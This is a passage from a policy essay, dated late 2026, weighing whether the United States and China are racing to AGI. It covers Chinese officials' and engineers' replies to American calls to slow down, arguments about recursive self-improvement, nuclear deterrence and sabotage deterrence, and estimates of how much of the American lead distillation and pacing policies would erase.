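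Some leading Chinese scientists also question the method that American companies are betting on. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

Chinese officials do talk about the dangers. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports that Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that nobody could ignore the growing risk of losing control of technology. In February 2025, Chinese researchers and policy specialists launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes with government support. The government has been working on a general AI law since 2023, but China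 still had none in December 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. These steps suggest that Beijing takes the risks seriously, but they don't prove that it would give up speed for safety, because a government could easily make speeches and set up institutions while still hurrying.

### The case that China is racing

Some of the strongest evidence that China is racing too dates from September 2026. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, described AI as the main arena of rivalry between the great powers. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) and set aside 60 per cent of it for its next model and for a system that can train itself. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Lab, joined ByteDance engineers in proposing a five-stage path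 to systems that improve their own code. Alibaba's chief executive had already named AGI as his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite.

Systems that train and improve themselves are the start of the feedback loop that racers believe would give the leader a lasting advantage, so some Chinese developers are now working directly on the technology at the center of the argument for racing. The new funding also makes a popular comparison out of date. Earlier in 2026, Transformer contrasted the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu (Z.ai) had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. In September, Z.ai raised more than twice its earlier total, though American companies were still spending far more.

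China may also be holding back only because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to stake everything on scale. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

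A government that doesn't want to race to AGI would publish much the same plans as one that wants to but lacks the chips. We could tell them apart if chips became plentiful. Laboratories that had been held back by a lack of compute would put the extra chips into much larger training runs, and a state that wanted AGI would start to concentrate them. If most of the chips went into serving customers and factories, the plans' emphasis on applications would look like a real preference.

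The evidence fits a Chinese state trying to spread AI quickly and Chinese companies trying to catch up, some of them aiming for AGI. Catching up for commercial reasons isn't racing in the sense used here, but a company that isn't racing can still overtake a rival that has stopped. China's motives matter more for predicting whether it would slow down if the United States did.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

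In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on frontier developers to slow the growth of their most powerful models, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. He also urged the US government to tighten its chip controls and crack down on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs. Exame reports that Amodei expected these measures to slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Chinese readers therefore saw the call for restraint alongside a plan to slow their own country's progress.

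Their engineers were scornful. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, argued that people who already have resources could withstand a pause but those still building a career could not, and that it could shut newcomers out of frontier AI before they had a chance to compete. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules.

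The Foreign Ministry's reply was milder. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development of AI and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good governance. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their technological supremacy, but in Qi's report that charge comes from Chinese commentators. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." He was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to race while the others hold back.

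The argument resumed at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, after Amodei and Altman had published new essays saying that their companies had slowed some of their work. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He said China should not hold back AI because of "one concern or another", and should restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own goals. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, which Faisal and The Free Press Journal relay. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in aviation and compulsory reporting of incidents.

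Gao advises the government but doesn't speak for it. His exception is a large one, because an AI that rewrites its own goals is close to what the American advocates of pacing fear. Amodei's newest essay proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. The panellists also saw room for China and America to cooperate on safety. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether to slow the development of other systems than about which systems are dangerous.

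These replies are weak evidence about whether China wants to win a race to superintelligence. A country that wanted to win would reject a slowdown, but so would one that thought AGI was far away, or one that was behind in an ordinary industry and suspected the leading country of trying to keep it there. The replies do show that Chinese developers are unlikely to slow down because American executives ask them to, especially when one of those executives also wants to cut off their supply of chips. How the Chinese government would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally is still unclear.

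### The race among American companies

The race between American companies is much easier to document, because the companies describe it themselves. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Altman has written that OpenAI is turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence. Meta has opened a laboratory to pursue superintelligence, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence plans to make nothing else. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that there is a race to AGI, but say American companies are running it and using China to justify it.

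Racing also makes companies somewhat less cautious, which is harder to observe from outside. The best public evidence is what the executives say about the pressure. In September 2026 Altman warned that competition should not take priority over safety, and by December he was saying that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost". The head of a company has reason to exaggerate how much its restraint set it back. But if the account is true, OpenAI could slow down without an agreement and was willing to accept the competitive disadvantage.

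The American government's position is less clear. Members of the Biden administration came to believe that the first country to reach AGI might dominate the rest, and they tried to keep China from reaching it. Several of Trump's officials reject that view. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the country has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

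The clearest race to AGI is therefore between companies that a single government could regulate.

### How preparing for a race can start one

Even if China isn't racing to AGI now, American preparations might lead it to start. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account of it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. But many measures that make one state safer make its neighbours less safe. A neighbour can't be sure what the first state intends, or what a later government might do with the same weapons, so it arms too. The first state then arms further, in the kind of feedback loop that Arbel and Tokson see in AI spending. Both end up less secure, even if both wanted only to be safe.

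Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from attack, as with a line of fortifications, a state can protect itself without alarming others. The dilemma is worst when striking first brings an advantage and offensive and defensive preparations look alike. Advanced AI could be close to that case. A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair or exploit them, and a foreign government can't tell from outside a data centre which use its owners intend. If the first superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, states would also have a reason to move first.

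The chip controls show how such a cycle can develop. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly out of fear that China would reach AGI first. According to Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), China responded by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, speeding up work on its own chipmaking tools and, in May 2024, announcing a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Each step gave Americans a new reason to fear Chinese ambitions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

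Talk can have a similar effect. American companies say that whoever loses the race will be permanently at the winner's mercy. Werner sees two logical responses for Chinese leaders who believe this. They could try to catch up by any means, including stealing the leading models, or try to stop AI development everywhere by disrupting the production of advanced chips.

Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it shows how language meant for American voters could affect the debate over AI safety in China.

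The mechanism fails when the rival's aims don't depend on what the other side does. A government bent on domination would treat restraint as an opportunity, and arming against it might deter it. A rival can also have harmless reasons to keep going, such as economic growth, and these seem to drive much of China's AI effort. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the AI+ plan is very much in line with how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier. China's 2024 chip fund was its third in a decade, so the drive for self-sufficiency began before the American controls. American fears of losing an AI race arose in response to China's 2017 plan.

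This history is awkward for both sides of the argument. If American talk of a race has barely changed Beijing's aims in almost a decade, then it has not yet provoked a state race to AGI, and the danger that such talk will create the race it describes is still only a danger. But American restraint would then also do little to slow the ordinary growth of Chinese AI. China hasn't started a crash programme, and restraint could plausibly keep it from doing so.

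Werner accepts that raising the alarm would be reasonable if China were moving as fast as it could while the United States lagged behind, but in 2024 she judged that China was about a year behind. A rival racing out of fear should speed up when threatened and slow down when reassured, while one determined to race anyway should do neither. The United States has threatened China often but, apart from relaxing some chip rules, has offered little reassurance, so nobody has properly tested whether reassurance would slow China down.

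## Would the first to build advanced AI keep a lasting advantage?

Whether it is worth alarming a rival to gain a lead in AI depends on what the leader could do with that lead. The argument for racing holds only if the lead brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Tan assumes by modelling the race as winner-takes-all.

### From a lead of months to dominance

In two 2024 essays from his *Situational Awareness* series, *From AGI to Superintelligence* and *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a lasting advantage to whoever built it first. He starts with AI research, which consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, running them and interpreting the results. An AI system could do all of this without a robot body. He estimated that the chips available by 2027 could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) an hour.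 If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that output equals the thinking of roughly 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if developers keep half the chips for experiments. By comparison, a leading laboratory in 2024 had a few hundred researchers.

The automated researchers would look for better algorithms, which let developers train a better model on the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms were already becoming about three times as efficient each year. He assumed that a million times as much research effort would speed up this progress only tenfold, because the researchers would have to share the chips they need for experiments. A decade of efficiency gains, a factor of 100,000, would then take a year.

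At the old pace, a developer six months ahead has algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, the same six-month lead makes its algorithms about 300 times as efficient, which leaves the rival much further behind in capability.

Superintelligent systems would then work on robotics, industry and weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year or more, and that military technology could advance by a century in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to be as decisive. If AI improves fast enough,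 he thinks a few months could be enough, because hacking might shut down a rival's forces before the leader had built many new weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects delays but nothing that would stop the process. For example, he expects it to take a few years to get robots working and perhaps two more before AI can do the last parts of a researcher's job. The objection he finds perhaps most compelling comes from James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers don't contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories if research effort matters so much. One possible answer is that academics lack chips, but if chips are the scarce input, automated researchers would be short of them too.

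### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

By 2026 AI was clearly helping AI researchers, but it was harder to tell how much it sped up their research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's published assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model put the self-reported productivity gain at about fourfold. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures and describes them as hard to interpret, though clearly rising. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

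Their model tests whether such gains are large enough to sustain themselves. Each improvement in algorithms helps AI look for the next one, but also tends to make the next one harder to find. Without more staff or chips, progress would keep accelerating only if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raised the rate of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. Even fully automated research might not meet that condition.

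Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. They find that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

A simplified version of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, not one they made themselves, shows how fragile the comparison is. Epoch's estimates imply that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. The threshold is then about 1/6.5, meaning each point must add about 15 per cent to research productivity. But estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model run from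 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Tenfold is roughly two triplings, so the same effort would produce twice as much progress, and the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, just below the estimated 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues stress the vast uncertainty in their data and model.

Taken at face value, their result weakens the case for racing now, because a leader whose research isn't accelerating by itself has less reason to expect a lead of months to grow much larger. But the feedback has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Aschenbrenner also argues that a single large burst of progress would be enough, even if it later died out.

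A leader could also pull far ahead in AI research and gain much less in its factories or armed forces. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that gets better at improving AI from AI that gets better at economically valuable work in general. If experiments limit the pace of research, automation may help the developer with the most chips more than the one that automates first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

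### How a lead can leak away

AI models are unusually easy to steal. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. AI companies generally rank at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to four or five. Aschenbrenner also warned that China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion, and finish first by taking less care.

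A follower can also learn from a leader without stealing anything, for example by distillation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point out that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder for each advance than the follower does to catch up.

Theft wouldn't make the two sides equal. Aschenbrenner's hundred million automated researchers would need tens of millions of chips, and a thief with a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many researchers. The leader could also improve its security, perhaps with help from AI. Until it does, hurrying may mainly bring forward the day when both sides have the technology. A developer can improve its security without a rival's agreement, so if it neglects security for speed, it does so by choice.

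### From software to weapons

A military advantage also depends on how quickly a country can put new ideas into use. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, examines this question through the history of general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy, and compares AI to electricity. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think a country is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured.

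Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI might improve dramatically through better software alone, on existing chips, so that manufacturing would not hold it back. Such fast progress would widen the gap between design and production, and the leader could have brilliant weapon designs long before it had many weapons. If factories take three years to turn designs into fleets of drones, a country six months ahead in software is only about six months ahead in drones, and its rival has had three years to prepare. Even if that lead meant a 300-fold advantage in algorithms, it would add only half a year's factory production.

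Aschenbrenner answers that robotics is mainly a software problem, that superintelligence would solve it, and that robots would then build more robots. Hacking is harder for sceptics to dismiss because it needs no new factories.

### Nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could even disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

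He argues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. Even a country that AGI had made vastly richer still could not invade North Korea safely.

To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles more or less at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or use underwater weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing partly because of American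 missile defences.

Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would protect states from conquest is less reassuring for countries that don't have them. He also accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its rival wouldn't risk a nuclear war to defend. China, for example, might use AI-guided missiles to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore be very valuable even if it didn't allow a state to dominate its rivals.

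Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon compares arguments that assume AI has unlimited powers to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he writes, racing to build it wouldn't make much sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. That is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires superintelligence to be strong enough to overcome nuclear deterrence but still safe in American hands.

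### A finishing line or a gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage from advanced AI may depend on how far ahead a country is. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. The phrase "getting to AGI first" suggests instead that one particular level would give power over everybody below it, so a country that reached it even a day early would win.

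If they are right, a rough tie is enough to keep a government from being dominated. How close it has to stay depends on how fast AI is advancing, since a delay that is harmless at today's speed could be dangerous during an intelligence explosion. A government that wants to dominate others would gain little from a narrow win, so it would have to race harder to open up a large gap. The fastest way to do that is an intelligence explosion, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the leading systems.

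### Would a rival let the leader finish?

A country that expected a rival to dominate it would have strong reasons to interfere with the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such interference to prevent a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, states would use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres to derail any project that aimed at superintelligence. If every major power expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, and think it would cost less and fail less often than spending heavily on a race.

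Sabotage may not be reliable enough to serve as a deterrent. Even states at war have seldom done severe, targeted damage by hacking, and a project with vast numbers of AI systems fixing its software could become very hard to penetrate. Missiles might then be the only remaining threat. But destroying data centres wouldn't stop progress in algorithms and chips, which would eventually let developers pass the old frontier with smaller, scattered machines. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to be temporary.

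The threat could also start a war by mistake. A government that didn't understand that its rival would attack to prevent superintelligence might keep building it until it was attacked. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that an advanced system was being trained there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the idea deserves study, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and a delay would leave more time for work on safety.

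Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily fight a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Leaders in both countries may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government facing a rival's decisive advantage might take the same risk.

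Leaders' beliefs matter here as much as AI's capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that a state might attack because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if Fearon is right that the fear is unfounded. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain approach to AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. But an open race would require countries to reveal their progress, and a country that expects sabotage has good reason to hide it.

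The threat of attack reduces the expected value of winning the race, especially when AGI looks likely to be decisive, because rivals then have a stronger motive to act before it arrives. If sabotage works, racing to superintelligence achieves little, and a country that has fallen behind can protect itself for a time without catching up. If sabotage fails, the leader may still build superintelligence, but only after giving a frightened nuclear power a reason to try something worse.

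## What would the United States lose if it slowed down alone?

However large the prize, a country with a big enough lead can take time for caution and still finish first. David Sacks thinks the American lead is tiny. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, he said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Dario Amodei wants to slow down, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. By this reasoning, a one-month halt would shorten the lead by one month. That is right only if Chinese developers would advance just as fast without new American models to learn from.

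### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. It uses its Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also rely on. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and measures the time since the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four months to 14. It was longest after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

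Epoch's measure is also rough. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American developers had passed that level on 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, so China was about eight months behind. But the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so it could have been far behind the best American models of that month or nearly level with them.

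Several measurements from 2026 suggest a smaller gap. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Chinese models four to seven months behind American ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, though the institute tested only cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. War on the Rocks cites a gap of 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a small difference may only mean that users can't tell two good models apart.

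Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to confirm that China was catching up. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). By November the US lead may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that it could reach about nine months, up from three to six.

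Epoch dates models from their public release, which probably hides part of the American lead. In a December 2026 analysis of unilateral slowing, the newsletter ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Its analyst therefore adds two months to the lead, based on a personal estimate.

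### What the compute gap should produce

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the lead from chips instead of test scores. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. IFP based the 6.5-month figure partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk concedes that such evidence is scarce.

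IFP's own August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), uses a smaller ratio, putting the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to that lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the compute ratio as nine to one. The larger ratio compares leading laboratories and the August one compares countries, which may explain some of the difference.

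The estimates of how much distillation helps agree more closely, but they aren't independent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* says the gap could almost double without distillation, but its source is Saif Khan, who co-wrote the IFP report.

America's advantage over China in producing chips is 50 to 100 times, far larger than its advantage in using them. Fist and colleagues attribute the difference to four ways China gets computing power: approved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, foundries that may be supplying Chinese front companies, and cloud services that legally rent out the best American chips. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that revived talk of China catching up, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

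### Riding behind the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after the cyclist who uses less energy to go the same speed by riding close behind another. A laboratory a few months behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work. It can also buy the datasets and practice tasks that frontier companies paid a premium for, at a fraction of the price. It may also benefit from spies or gossip.

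Distillation has become more useful because American companies now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the finished solutions. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model.

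Chinese companies have been collecting such examples in bulk. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months.

These counts show how much the companies took, but not how much they gained from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns reported in February "very mixed". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning a laboratory does afterwards. The author suspects that Chinese companies distil because it is cheaper than paying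 human experts, and says China has plenty of experts whose work could replace distillation.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* adds that a cut-off would hurt laboratories inside large technology companies less, because they can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of these laboratories distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign so far, with 151 million exchanges. Alibaba may still need distillation less than a start-up does, but it evidently considers it worth doing.

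Scarcity can also make engineers inventive. Modern War Institute notes that DeepSeek built a model that rivaled the best American ones with severely limited compute, and that other Chinese laboratories used its innovations within months. American laboratories could use them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute much more than those with a lot. It adds that copying a leader's ideas or outputs mainly helps a follower catch up. To overtake the leader, the follower has to find better algorithms and data faster than the leader does.

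The current gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to what the United States would lose by slowing down alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China could produce alone from those that depend on American chips, models and ideas. If the United States slowed down, only the capabilities China could produce alone would keep growing at full speed.

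### A year at half speed

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and works at half its normal pace for 12 months, making six months' worth of progress. A follower that needs nothing from the leader makes 12 months' worth in that time, which cuts the lead to one month.

Now suppose that half of the follower's progress comes from borrowing the leader's work. Over the year, the follower still makes six months' worth of progress on its own, but it gains only three months' worth from borrowing, because the leader is producing new work at half the usual rate. The follower therefore makes nine months' worth of progress while the leader makes six, which closes three months of the gap and leaves the leader still four months ahead. The table shows the same calculation for a milder slowdown and for a complete stop.

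| Leader's pace for 12 months | Result with an independent follower | Result with a half-dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | Leader 4 months ahead | Leader 5.5 months ahead |
| Half | Leader 1 month ahead | Leader 4 months ahead |
| Stopped | Follower 5 months ahead | Leader 1 month ahead |

IFP estimates that distillation recovers half the US lead. That doesn't quite establish that China is half-dependent, because distillation could recover half the lead without supplying half of China's progress. The two are equivalent if distillation always halves the lead that the United States would have without it. A year at half speed in the United States would cut that lead from 13 months to seven, so the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5. But if distillation always recovers 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall to half a month. The halving assumption seems likelier,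 since a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, but nobody has measured it.

The illustration also leaves out delays. Chinese developers learn from models released months earlier, so an American slowdown might not affect them until it was well under way. The illustration treats every month of progress as equal, which would stop being true if AI research began to speed itself up. And it assumes that the Chinese government would do nothing new, though that government might spend more if it saw the United States slow down.

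### Two ways to slow down

A ChinaTalk analyst thinks two policies might be both politically possible and effective. One would limit the compute American companies put into development or their use of AI to automate AI research. The analyst concludes that the United States would then lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

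IFP's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose, though IFP did not make this calculation. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Laboratories that gave up half their compute would eventually lose about 3.25 of the 13 months, and the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to between three and five, depending on how the effect of distillation changes. Giving up three-quarters would double the loss to about 6.5 of the 13 months and could eliminate the actual lead.

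Most safety rules would set the United States back much less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant 2 per cent more time, a year's work would take about a week longer.

Under ChinaTalk's other policy, companies would keep developing models at full speed but spend longer testing each one before release. If drafting off American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies wait an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later. The gap between the two countries' released models could then shrink while the gap between the models they have actually developed stayed the same or grew. Epoch's index wouldn't show this because it uses public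 release dates.

Delaying the release of models isn't pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. It would give outsiders longer to prepare for each model. But it would do little to reduce the danger that a company loses control of a system it is still testing, and Fist and colleagues worry that a widening gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in one company. Much of what a delay takes from Chinese developers is the chance to distill new models, so delays would also achieve less once companies could stop distillation by other means.

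ChinaTalk's analyst acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like and that every version involves trade-offs. Estimates of how much China gains from drafting vary widely, and the answer depends on the date. If China depends on drafting much less than IFP thinks, holding back releases would shrink the American lead without any benefit, and limits on compute would end it sooner.

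### What a count of months leaves out

Slowing down would cost American companies revenue, which pays for chips and staff. ChinaTalk expects this loss but doubts that the money would go to Chinese rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. Because those models are free, revenue is a poor measure of what America might lose. A customer who switches to one pays its developer nothing but still builds on Chinese technology, which counts as a loss by Sacks's definition of winning.

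A company that stops may also find it hard to start again. Researchers might leave, investors might put their money elsewhere, and a government that had imposed a limit could take months to lift it. Fist and colleagues suggest moving chips and people from the riskiest automated research to safety work and commercial products. That would be easier to reverse than a shutdown, because the teams would stay together and the data centres would keep running.

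Parrack considers what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident, and finds reassurance in the country's compute advantage. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments in parallel. A leader that had slowed down but kept its chips could therefore speed up faster than its rival.

This argument is weaker if China pools its compute and the United States doesn't, an objection that Parrack also discusses. A nine-to-one advantage split evenly among five American companies would leave each with less than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project. China had shown no sign of pooling its chips by the spring of 2026. The American companies could pool theirs too, but they would need a reason and probably the government's permission.

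### Buying more time

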